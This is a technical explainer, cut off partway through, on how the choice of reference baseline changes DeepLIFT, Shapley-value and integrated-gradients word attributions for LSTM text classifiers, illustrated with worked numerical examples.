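# Choosing a reference baseline for DeepLIFT and Shapley-style word attributions in text classifiers

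## Word attributions and the reference input they depend on

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of several classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's learned weights which words led to a particular result. Word attribution methods try to show this by giving each word a signed number for how much it moved the classifier's score for a class. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) does this, as do methods that use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Both compare the classifier's output on the text with its output on a reference input, which many papers and software libraries call a baseline, and divide the difference among the words. Someone has to choose the reference, and a different choice can give different numbers for the same text and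 classifier.

### From a review to a score

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, studied a network that sorts one-sentence film reviews into five classes, from "very negative" to "very positive". One review reads "do n't waste your money ." The spaces separate tokens, the units into which software splits a text before a network can use it. This review has six: *do*, *n't*, *waste*, *your*, *money* and the full stop. Most tokens are whole words, and people in the field tend to call both "words".

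The software then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Each embedding in this network has 60 numbers, so the review becomes six vectors, $x_1$ to $x_6$, or 360 numbers in all.

A recurrent network takes these vectors in order, one per step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors along as it goes: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is what the rest of the network gets to use. Both start at zero. At step $t$ the LSTM computes

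$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t && \text{(hidden state)}
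\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$ come from training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The input gate controls how much of the candidate $g_t$, the new content at this step, enters the memory. The forget gate controls how much of the old memory remains, and the output gate controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

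Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, unrolled the fifth equation over a whole text of $T$ words:

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

Each word adds one term to the memory, and the forget gate at every later step shrinks that term. The gates depend on earlier words through $h_{t-1}$, so the term *waste* leaves in the final memory depends on the *n't* before it and the *money* after it. Each word's term therefore reflects its neighbours too, which is one reason scoring words in a recurrent network is harder than reading off a weight.

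A gated recurrent unit (GRU) does a similar job without a separate memory cell. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that the GRU merges the input and forget gates into a single update gate $z_t$. Its new hidden state is a weighted mix of the old state and a candidate $\tilde h_t$, given by $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$. A reset gate scales how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

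After the last word, a linear layer turns the final hidden state into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function (or, with two classes, the sigmoid $\sigma$) then converts the logits into probabilities. The network of Arras and colleagues also has a second LSTM that processes the same words in reverse, and the linear layer takes the final hidden states of both LSTMs.

Word attributions can change depending on whether they explain the logit or the probability. The main DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), gives an example in which the logit is the sum of two inputs. Both are zero in the reference, so the reference probability is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the probability is almost 1, and the first input gets the whole difference of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability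 is still almost 1, but each input gets 0.25, so the first input's score halves even though its value has doubled. Its score on the logit would have risen from 50 to 100, which is why the paper recommends scoring logits.

With more than two classes, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a word that raises every logit equally has no effect on them. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a word's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each one.

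### From embedding dimensions to words

An attribution method scores the inputs that the network really receives, and for the six-token review those are 360 numbers. A reader wants six scores. The usual step is to add up the scores of all the dimensions that belong to one word:

$$R_t = \sum_{d} R_{t,d}$$

Here $R_{t,d}$ is the score of dimension $d$ of word $t$. If a word had three dimensions with scores of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 (invented numbers), its attribution would be their sum, 0.6. Arras and colleagues summed scores this way. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) does the same for an LSTM that classifies longer film reviews with 32-dimensional embeddings.

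A plain sum keeps the sign and the units. If the scores of all 360 dimensions add up to some change in the logit, the six word scores add up to the same change. Some common variants lose this property. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) divides the summed scores by their overall size, which makes texts easier to compare but means that a score of 0.6 no longer represents a change of 0.6 in the logit.

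Losing the sign does more damage, because the scores no longer show whether a word counts for or against the class. Arras and colleagues compared two methods on their reviews. One squares gradients, so it can only give positive scores. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (a relative of DeepLIFT), gives signed scores. When the class to explain was "very negative", the squared gradients gave fairly high scores to *thrilling* and *must-see*, although these words count against that class. Layer-wise relevance propagation separated the words that supported the class from those that opposed it. In "do n't waste your money .", it gave *waste* a positive score for "very negative" and *n't* a negative one.

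### Compared with what?

To measure how much *waste* mattered in "do n't waste your money .", one has to say what the input would be without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind an alternative in which the cause is absent. An LSTM would accept the five tokens that remain after deleting *waste*, but "do n't your money ." is a strange sentence with its own effect on the network. DeepLIFT also compares every unit of the network with its value on the reference, step by step, so it needs an input in place of *waste*.

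An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that the same model can give different rankings of its inputs, depending on the question asked. The model predicts a client's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The client has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The next dollar should go into the second, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. But the first contributed more to the final \$115,000, with \$105,000 against \$10,000 from the second.

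The second answer is based on an implicit comparison with a client who invested nothing. Suppose we instead compare the client with a neighbour who also put \$100,000 into the first investment but skipped the second, and ended up with \$105,000. The difference between them is \$10,000, all of it from the second investment. The first contributes nothing to the difference because both put the same amount into it.

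A word's attribution also depends on the reference input. The word *waste* may raise the score for "very negative" a good deal compared with an input that carries no information, but add little or nothing compared with other scathing reviews, full of words like *boring* and *stupid*. Both attributions can be correct because they measure the word's effect against different references.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard toy model of chaos, and used the equations to work out what a correct explanation would look like. They treated methods with no reference, a built-in reference and a user-chosen reference as separate families, and found that the families address different questions rather than converging on one true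 explanation. Forecasting three variables is very different from classifying film reviews, but in both cases the meaning of a score depends on the comparison used to compute it.

### Text has no blank page

A black image is an obvious baseline for image classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it is a valid input and that people also see it as the absence of a signal. They concede that the nearest equivalent for text, an embedding of all zeros, is not a valid input because it does not correspond to any text. They still recommend it, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Enguehard is more doubtful, because a vector of zeros could lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning, and nothing in the way language models work rules this out.

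When an LSTM receives zeros at every step, its candidate at the first step is $\tanh(b_g)$ and its input gate is $\sigma(b_i)$, so the memory becomes $\sigma(b_i)\odot\tanh(b_g)$. Unless the bias $b_g$ is zero, the memory becomes nonzero without any text, and the final logits can depend on the number of empty steps.

Other stand-ins for a blank text have similar problems. One is a text made up only of padding, the token that software adds to short texts to bring them up to a fixed length. A neutral input should give an output close to zero, but *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a language model's output was 1.40 for a single padding token, 0.69 for fifty and 1.12 for a hundred.

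Zeros and padding probably make poor baselines because of how models are trained. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argue that replacing a word with zeros produces a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and that the resulting interpretations mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that models trained to predict the next word never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. That work instead explains models trained to fill in masked words, which do learn a representation of missing information.

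A recurrent classifier trained only on labelled reviews has never had to classify a text made of padding alone, though its training data may well have included padding. Ancona and colleagues, for instance, padded their shorter reviews to 500 words, but that padding always accompanied a real review.

In practice, people use a few imperfect substitutes. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the zero vector, the average embedding, and the tokens for unknown or masked words. One can also compare with real texts.

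### How the reference became an explicit choice

Older methods also had a reference, though users rarely had to think about it. Multiplying each input by its gradient, a common method that takes little compute, amounts to comparing the input with zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, even if the user never sees or sets one.

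DeepLIFT made the choice explicit. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) introduced a "reference input" that the user defines to suit the task. The 2017 paper called the choice critical and suggested making it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Its examples came from domains where the background is fairly clear. For handwritten digits, it used all zeros, the colour of the empty page. For DNA, it used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of each sequence, averaging the scores over several copies. It did not test the method on text.

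The 2017 DeepLIFT paper made more cautious claims about recurrent networks than the 2016 version. The 2016 version described DeepLIFT as able to handle the gated memory units in these networks. The 2017 version said only that the approach could prove especially useful there, and it listed among its open questions how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks and how to compute a good reference from data.

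The first of these questions soon proved to be a real problem when Ancona and colleagues found that standard DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results on LSTMs because of the multiplications in the gates. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, also cannot access the building blocks of PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU, according to its *Deep Lift* documentation. The second question, about the reference, is harder to settle with better code because the right comparison depends on what the user wants to know.

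### What hangs on the highlighted words

Most people, including developers debugging a model, see word attributions as coloured text that doesn't show the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, then used attributions to see which words it relied on. Most were sensible, such as "how many" for a number, but the network had also learned to treat *charles* as a sign of a yes/no question. They found this fault using the zero embedding as the reference. With another reference, *charles* might have stood out less, or more. A developer who sees no suspicious words highlighted has therefore learned only that none stood out against the reference used.

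Comparing several methods adds to the problem, because they may use different references. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) explains LSTM and convolutional classifiers of news articles with three methods. One is SHAP, a popular package of Shapley-style methods, and another is integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the path from the reference to the text. The paper describes SHAP as typically measuring against the model's average output, and integrated gradients as typically starting from a zero vector or a black image. With those defaults, the two methods would score some words differently even if both were computed perfectly.

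All the genuine articles in that study came from Reuters, so a classifier could do well by recognising the agency's house style. Word highlights are a natural place to look for signs of this, but Siwek and colleagues warn that when explanations diverge, users may accept the ones that fit what they already believed.

Other people use highlights to justify a decision. Enguehard mentions the detection of hate speech on social media, where a biased classifier can do harm. Suppose a forum removes a post and shows its author the words that counted against it. If the reference is a set of ordinary posts from the same forum, slang that everyone there uses will tend to get a low score, even if the classifier reacts to it strongly. With a blank-like reference, the same slang may get a high score. The author would draw different conclusions about what to change from the two displays, and could not tell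 from the colours alone which reference the forum used.

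## How the reference enters DeepLIFT and Shapley scores

The forum could show a post's author two different displays for the same post because the reference is part of the calculation. In DeepLIFT, it affects the total divided among the words, how much each input has changed, and the weight given to that change inside the network. Shapley-style methods use the reference in every partly replaced text they run through the classifier.

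### DeepLIFT: two passes forward and one back

DeepLIFT runs the network on the text, then on the reference input, and stores the value of every unit both times. If a unit has the value $t$ on the text and $t^0$ on the reference, its difference from reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. The user chooses reference values only for the input layer. The second pass computes the reference values of all later units, including the gates and hidden states of an LSTM.

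The method then divides the output's difference among the inputs. Write $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ for the part of $\Delta t$ that goes to input $x_i$. Shrikumar and colleagues require these contributions to add up, a property they call summation-to-delta:

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Suppose the logit for "very negative" is 3.1 on a scathing review and 0.4 on the reference. The word attributions then add up to the difference, 2.7. If the reference is instead another scathing review with a logit of 3.0, they add up to only 0.1, so negative scores must nearly cancel any large positive ones.

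To work back from the output to the words, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that produced it:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

It resembles a gradient, except that it describes the whole step from the reference value to the actual value instead of a tiny step around the actual value. Multipliers also combine as gradients do. If inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

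$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j} \cdot m_{y_j \to z}$$

With this chain rule, a single backward pass gives a multiplier for every input. Multiplying it by $\Delta x_i$ gives the input's score.

The multipliers of each layer come from a rule for that kind of layer. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The bias $b$ is the same in both forward passes and cancels, so the multiplier of $x_i$ is simply $w_i$. The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, such as $\sigma$, $\tanh$ and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, x)$. Such a function has only one input to credit, so summation-to-delta fixes the multiplier:

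$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x) - f(x^0)}{x - x^0}$$

If $x$ is very close to $x^0$, the division becomes unstable, and Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient there.

The DeepLIFT paper illustrates the method with a small network that computes $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which is the sum $x_1 + x_2$ capped at 1. The inputs could represent two complaints in a review, either of which is enough to bring the score to 1. When both are present, at $(1, 1)$, the gradient is zero for each, since making either complaint slightly weaker would leave the score at 1.

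DeepLIFT still gives both inputs nonzero scores. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, the quantity inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is $-1/-2 = 0.5$. The linear steps before and after the ReLU each have a multiplier of −1, so the product of the three multipliers is 0.5 for each input. Each input has changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the change in $y$ from 0 to 1.

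With $(0.5, 0)$ as the reference, the first complaint is already half present and the reference output is 0.5. The quantity inside the ReLU goes from 0.5 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 0.5 to 0, so the multiplier is $-0.5/-1.5 = 1/3$. The inputs change by 0.5 and 1, which gives them scores of 1/6 and 1/3. Changing only the reference has lowered the multiplier from 1/2 to 1/3. A program must therefore recompute DeepLIFT's multipliers for each new reference.

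Ancona and colleagues write the Rescale score as $(x_i - r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the reference value, times a modified gradient in which the ratio above replaces the derivative of every nonlinear function. The reference therefore affects an input's score through both the difference $x_i - r_i$ and the ratio. The formula holds for networks without multiplications between units, which excludes the gates of an LSTM.

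The Rescale rule can also miss an input whose effect cancels another's. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ with a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$, although setting either input to zero would make the output zero. A third rule, RevealCancel, splits the change entering the ReLU into its positive part, 3, and its negative part, −1. It then averages each part's effect on its own with its effect when added after the other part, which gives both inputs 0.5. However, RevealCancel can also give credit to weak signals that together stay below a unit's threshold and may be noise. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule in such cases.

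### Shapley values with words as players

The baseline Shapley value starts from a different question. It asks what happens to the output as the words of the reference give way, one at a time, to the words of the text. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when the words in $S$ have their own embeddings and all others have their reference values. The score of word $t$ is

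$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $t$. So $\phi_t$ is the change in the output when word $t$ switches on, averaged over all orders. As in DeepLIFT, the scores add up to the output on the text minus the reference output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) named the method and listed the axioms that uniquely determine it.

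In another invented example, a classifier's logit for "positive" on the two-word review "not bad" is 0.8 with the full text, −1.2 when a blank reference value replaces *not*, −0.4 when it replaces *bad*, and 0 when it replaces both. Starting with both words blank, restoring *not* first changes the logit by −0.4, and restoring it second changes the logit by 2.0, from −1.2 to 0.8. Its score is the average of these changes, 0.8. For *bad*, the changes are −1.2 and 1.2, so its score is 0 even though the word has a large effect in both orders.

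If the reference is instead the real text "very bad", with a logit of −1.5, *bad* still gets exactly zero, but this time because the reference has the same word in the same place, so switching it changes nothing. *Not* gets the entire difference of 2.3. DeepLIFT also gives zero to any input that equals its reference value, because it multiplies by $\Delta x_i$. A zero score can mean that the classifier ignores a word, that the word's effects cancel, or that the reference has the same word in the same place.

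The number of partly replaced texts doubles with each added word. The six-token review from the previous section has 64 versions, and a 20-word text has about a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 inputs. For longer texts, programs sample random orders, which gives the right answer on average but adds noise.

Of the 64 versions of the short review, 63 contain at least one reference value, so an odd reference influences the scores through many model outputs besides the reference output. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that some mixtures of input and reference would look very different from anything in the training data and distort the attributions.

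Shapley scores also depend on whether the players are words or embedding dimensions. Suppose the output is $abc$, where $a$ and $b$ are the dimensions of one word and $c$ is the only dimension of another. All three are 1 in the text and 0 in the reference. If the players are dimensions, each gets 1/3, so the first word gets a total of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. If the players are words, each gets 1/2, because the output is 0 when either word is set to its reference. DeepLIFT scores dimensions and adds up the scores for each word afterwards, so even a perfect approximation of Shapley values over dimensions could differ from Shapley values over words.

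Programs that report "SHAP values" may be estimating yet another quantity. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines these values through conditional expectations, removing words by averaging the model's output over texts that share the remaining words. Its approximations, however, mostly treat the inputs as independent and replace removed words with reference values or values from data. Conditional and baseline scores can differ greatly. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes $y^2$ and never uses its other input, $x$. At the point $(5, 5)$, which is very rare in their data, the conditional version gives $x$ and $y$ about 11.25 each, while the baseline Shapley value gives $x$ zero for any reference.

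### Integrated gradients, and the zero inside gradient times input

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs from their reference values to their actual values at the same rate, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha (x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The network's input is the reference at $\alpha = 0$, the text at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. These scores also add up to the output on the text minus the output on the reference. A program approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5% of that difference in most of their networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was strongly nonlinear. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

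Sundararajan and Najmi explain how this relates to the Shapley value. Cut each input's change into many small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute Shapley values. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches integrated gradients, provided the function is smooth. The two methods therefore share a parent but can disagree. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero reference, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the baseline Shapley value gives 170 and 46. For the minimum of two numbers, integrated gradients gives everything to the smaller one and the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective". (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum of 5 and 1, but their own definition gives 0.5 each.)

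DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approximates integrated gradients with less computation. It takes the average slope of each nonlinear function between its reference value and its actual value, rather than averaging the gradient of the whole network along the path. The two methods give identical results when a network has a single nonlinear function applied to a weighted sum, as in the example with two complaints, but they can differ when it has more layers.

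Gradient times input, whose score is $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$ with the gradient taken at the text itself, implicitly uses the zero reference. To see why, extend the function from $x$ to another point $r$ along a straight line with the slope it has at $x$:

$$f(x) - f(r) \approx \sum_i (x_i - r_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Setting $r = 0$ turns each term into $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Sarpong and Commey describe this method as integrated gradients with a single step and a zero reference. Because it evaluates the gradient at only one point, its scores need not add up to $f(x) - f(0)$. Multiplying the gradient by $x_i - r_i$ instead makes the reference explicit, as Shrikumar and colleagues did for DNA.

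For the two complaints at $(1, 1)$, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference from reference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The methods other than the plain gradient agree under the first reference but disagree under the second, so methods that agree under one reference may not agree under another.

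### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that DeepLIFT could quickly estimate Shapley values for a neural network. Their method, Deep SHAP, computes Shapley values for small components of the network and passes them backwards with DeepLIFT's chain rule. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain that when a nonlinear function has one input, that input's exact Shapley value is the whole change in the function's output. The Rescale rule then divides this change among the inputs of the weighted sum that feeds the function, as if the function were linear. This is an approximation, but it takes only about as long as a backward pass, and the attributions still add up to the total change in output.

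For the minimum of 3 and 1, the Rescale rule gives attributions of 0 and 1, while the exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. That can't be true in general, because a network with only those layers can compute the minimum.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that layer-by-layer scores depend on the order in which the network computes a function. Take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all inputs 1 in the text and 0 in the reference. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then the result by $x_3$, the layered method gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with $x_2$ and $x_3$, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each. When a DeepSHAP result with one reference differs from a sampled Shapley value with another, the difference may therefore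 come mostly from the method, so isolating the effect of the reference requires keeping the method fixed.

### A classifier that adds up its words

The effect of the reference is easiest to see in a classifier that adds up one number per word. Let its logit be $f = b + \sum_t w \cdot e_t$, where $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$ and the weights $w$ are the same at every position. For the text "not good film", let the terms $w \cdot e_t$ be −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. With the zero reference, these terms are also the words' scores.

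Now replace the zero vector by the mean embedding $m$, and let $w \cdot m = 0.4$. Every score drops by 0.4:

| Word | Zero reference | Mean-embedding reference |
|---|---|---|
| *not* | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| *good* | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| *film* | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The total has also changed, because the reference output has risen from $b$ to $b + 1.2$. "Not good film" looks positive compared with a blank text but very slightly negative compared with three average words.

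The general result takes one line. With the same reference vector $r$ at every position,

$$\phi_t = w \cdot (e_t - r) = w \cdot e_t - c, \qquad c = w \cdot r$$

The constant $c$ is the same for all words, so changing the reference does not affect the difference between any two scores or their order from most positive to most negative. It does change the sign of the score for every word whose term lies between 0 and $c$, like *film* here.

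The order by absolute size can change too. For two words with terms $a > b$, the first has the larger absolute score if $(a - c)^2 > (b - c)^2$, which simplifies to $c < (a + b)/2$, so the order flips when $c$ passes the midpoint between the terms. For *film* and *not* the midpoint is 0.05, so a shift of 0.4 gives *not* the larger absolute score. For *good* and *not* the midpoint is 0.4, which is why they tie at 0.6. A display of the "most important" words by absolute size could therefore show different words under the two references, even though the signed order is identical.

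All the methods above, including gradient times difference from reference, give the same scores in this case. Ancona and colleagues proved this for linear models with a zero reference, and the argument carries over to any other reference. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, is the same result with the average input as the reference. They give the starting value as $b$, but this is right only if the weighted averages add up to zero. In the example, the starting value is $b + 1.2$.

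Real classifiers sometimes come close to this. Ancona and colleagues trained a small network without recurrence on film reviews and found that all their methods gave nearly the same attributions, a sign that each word contributed almost independently of its context. The network's accuracy was 87.3%, the same as their LSTM's.

The equal shift depends on the set-up. If the weights differ by position, word $t$ shifts by its own amount, $w_t \cdot r$, and the signed order may change. The same can happen if the reference is a real text, with a different word at each position. The shift also depends on how the scores of the embedding dimensions are combined into one number per word. A sum or an average keeps the shift equal, but many studies take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. This removes the sign, and a change of reference no longer moves all the words by the same amount.

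Some evidence still favors the L2 norm. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used multilingual transformers to compare attributions for English sentences with those for their translations. For gradient times input, the average rank correlation was 0.72 with the L2 norm and only 0.06 with the average over dimensions. But consistency across languages does not make up for losing the sign of the attributions.

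### A classifier that multiplies

An LSTM multiplies its gates by its candidate and its memory, and multiplication removes the guarantee about the signed order. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why. It expands a model into a sum of terms, some of which involve the change in a single input and clearly belong to that input. Others involve changes in several inputs at once, and an attribution method has to divide them among those inputs.

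Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with the same reference value $r$ for both inputs. The difference from the reference output is

$$x_1 x_2 - r^2 = r(x_1 - r) + r(x_2 - r) + (x_1 - r)(x_2 - r)$$

The first term belongs to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$. The Shapley value splits the third equally, which gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - r)(x_2 + r), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - r)(x_1 + r)$$

Integrated gradients gives the same answer here, since the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the average of $x_2$ along the path is $(x_2 + r)/2$. At the point $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2, three references produce three different stories:

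| Reference value $r$ | Reference output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $r = 1$, the second input equals its reference value, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. With $r = -1$, $x_2$ gets all the credit, even though $x_1$ is further from its reference value. Raising $x_1$ from −1 to 2 lowers the product by 3 when $x_2$ is −1 and raises it by 3 when $x_2$ is 1, so the two effects cancel. Between the last two rows, the change of reference reverses the order of the inputs' signed scores, which could not happen in the additive classifier. The total is 1 in both rows, so a summation-to-delta check would not distinguish them.

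LSTM gates lie between 0 and 1, so their reference value cannot be −1, but the same thing happens with realistic numbers. Suppose the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 0.8, so their product adds 0.72 to the memory. If their reference values are 0.5 and 0, the gate gets 0.16 of the credit and the candidate gets 0.56. If the reference values are 0.1 and 0.7, the gate gets 0.60 and the candidate gets 0.05. Both depend on the current word and on earlier ones, but usually to different degrees, so moving credit between them can also move it between words, for instance from *waste* to the *n't* before it. DeepLIFT needs an extra rule for such products because the Linear and Rescale rules do not cover them.

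### Averaging scores is different from averaging references

When no single reference is convincing, one can use several. There are two similar-sounding ways to do this. The first computes scores for each reference and averages the scores. The second averages the references and computes the scores once.

Averaging the scores from two references can give a different result from scoring against the average reference, as the product at $(2, 1)$ shows. With $r = 1$ the scores are $(1, 0)$ and with $r = -1$ they are $(0, 1)$, so the averaged scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The average of the two references is $r = 0$, which gives scores of $(1, 1)$. Averaged scores add up to the output minus the average reference output, $2 - 1 = 1$. Scores for the averaged reference add up to the output minus the output on that reference, $2 - 0 = 2$.

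The gap comes from the $r^2$ term in the expanded formula, $\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x_1 x_2 + r(x_1 - x_2) - r^2\big)$. Averaging the middle term over several references gives the same result as inserting the average reference, but the average of $r^2$ exceeds the square of the average reference by the variance of the references. Compared with using the average reference, averaging the scores therefore lowers each input's score by half the variance, which is 0.5 in this example. The gap grows as the references differ more. A linear model has no squared term, so the two procedures agree.

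The original Deep SHAP used a single reference equal to the average input. Chen and colleagues corrected this in 2019, proving that Shapley values for a set of references require computing scores against each reference separately and then averaging them. Sundararajan and Najmi call the averaged Shapley values Random Baseline Shapley. DeepSHAP now means DeepLIFT scores averaged over a reference set. Averaging does not remove the error from DeepLIFT's approximation for each reference, and it multiplies the computation by the number of references.

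Scores computed with the mean-embedding reference can still correctly describe how the text differs from one particular artificial input, but it would be a mistake to present them as a comparison with typical texts. An LSTM's output on a row of mean embeddings can be far from its average output on real reviews. Anyone unsure which procedure a program follows can add up the scores and check which of these two outputs, subtracted from the output on the text, gives that sum.

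Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, use images to show why a set of references can help. With an all-black image as the only reference, DeepLIFT gave dark pixels very little credit, even where they looked important, because they hardly differed from the reference. Averaging over 1,000 random training images removed most of this bias. The closest parallel in text is a word that appears in the same position in both the input and a reference. The word gets zero credit against that reference, but it is unlikely to match all the other references in the set.

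The make-up of the set still matters. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. They used two reference sets of real people from the same survey and averaged correctly over each. His age and sex had large scores when the set was the general population. When it was other older men, his sex had no effect, his age had less, and his physical activity mattered much more, since older people are less active on average.

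An average can also hide a conflict between references. The average scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for the product suggest that the two inputs share the credit, but each reference assigned all the credit to a different input. Only the separate scores show this, so it is worth storing them before averaging.

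## The candidate references and the question each one asks

Some references for text imitate an empty document, so the scores measure everything the words contribute. Others replace the words with something ordinary, such as an average word or a neutral sentence. Scores against these references measure only the contribution of what sets the text apart from ordinary text.

Every reference requires a choice of which token positions to replace. Classifiers often receive tokens that are not part of the text, such as markers for its start and end. Sundararajan and colleagues left these two markers in place when they zeroed the embeddings in their LSTM translation system. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) kept the markers and any padding unchanged in BERTAgent, a transformer that rates how strongly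 a text expresses agency (a focus on setting and reaching goals). An input that equals its reference value gets a score of zero, so the unchanged markers and padding do too. If the reference changed the markers, they would take a share of the total, and the word scores alone would no longer add up to it.

### The zero vector

The zero reference replaces every word's embedding with zeros. It takes one line of code and works with any network that uses embeddings. An LSTM that receives all zeros updates its memory using only its state and biases, so the scores describe how the output for the text differs from the output after the same number of steps with no word input.

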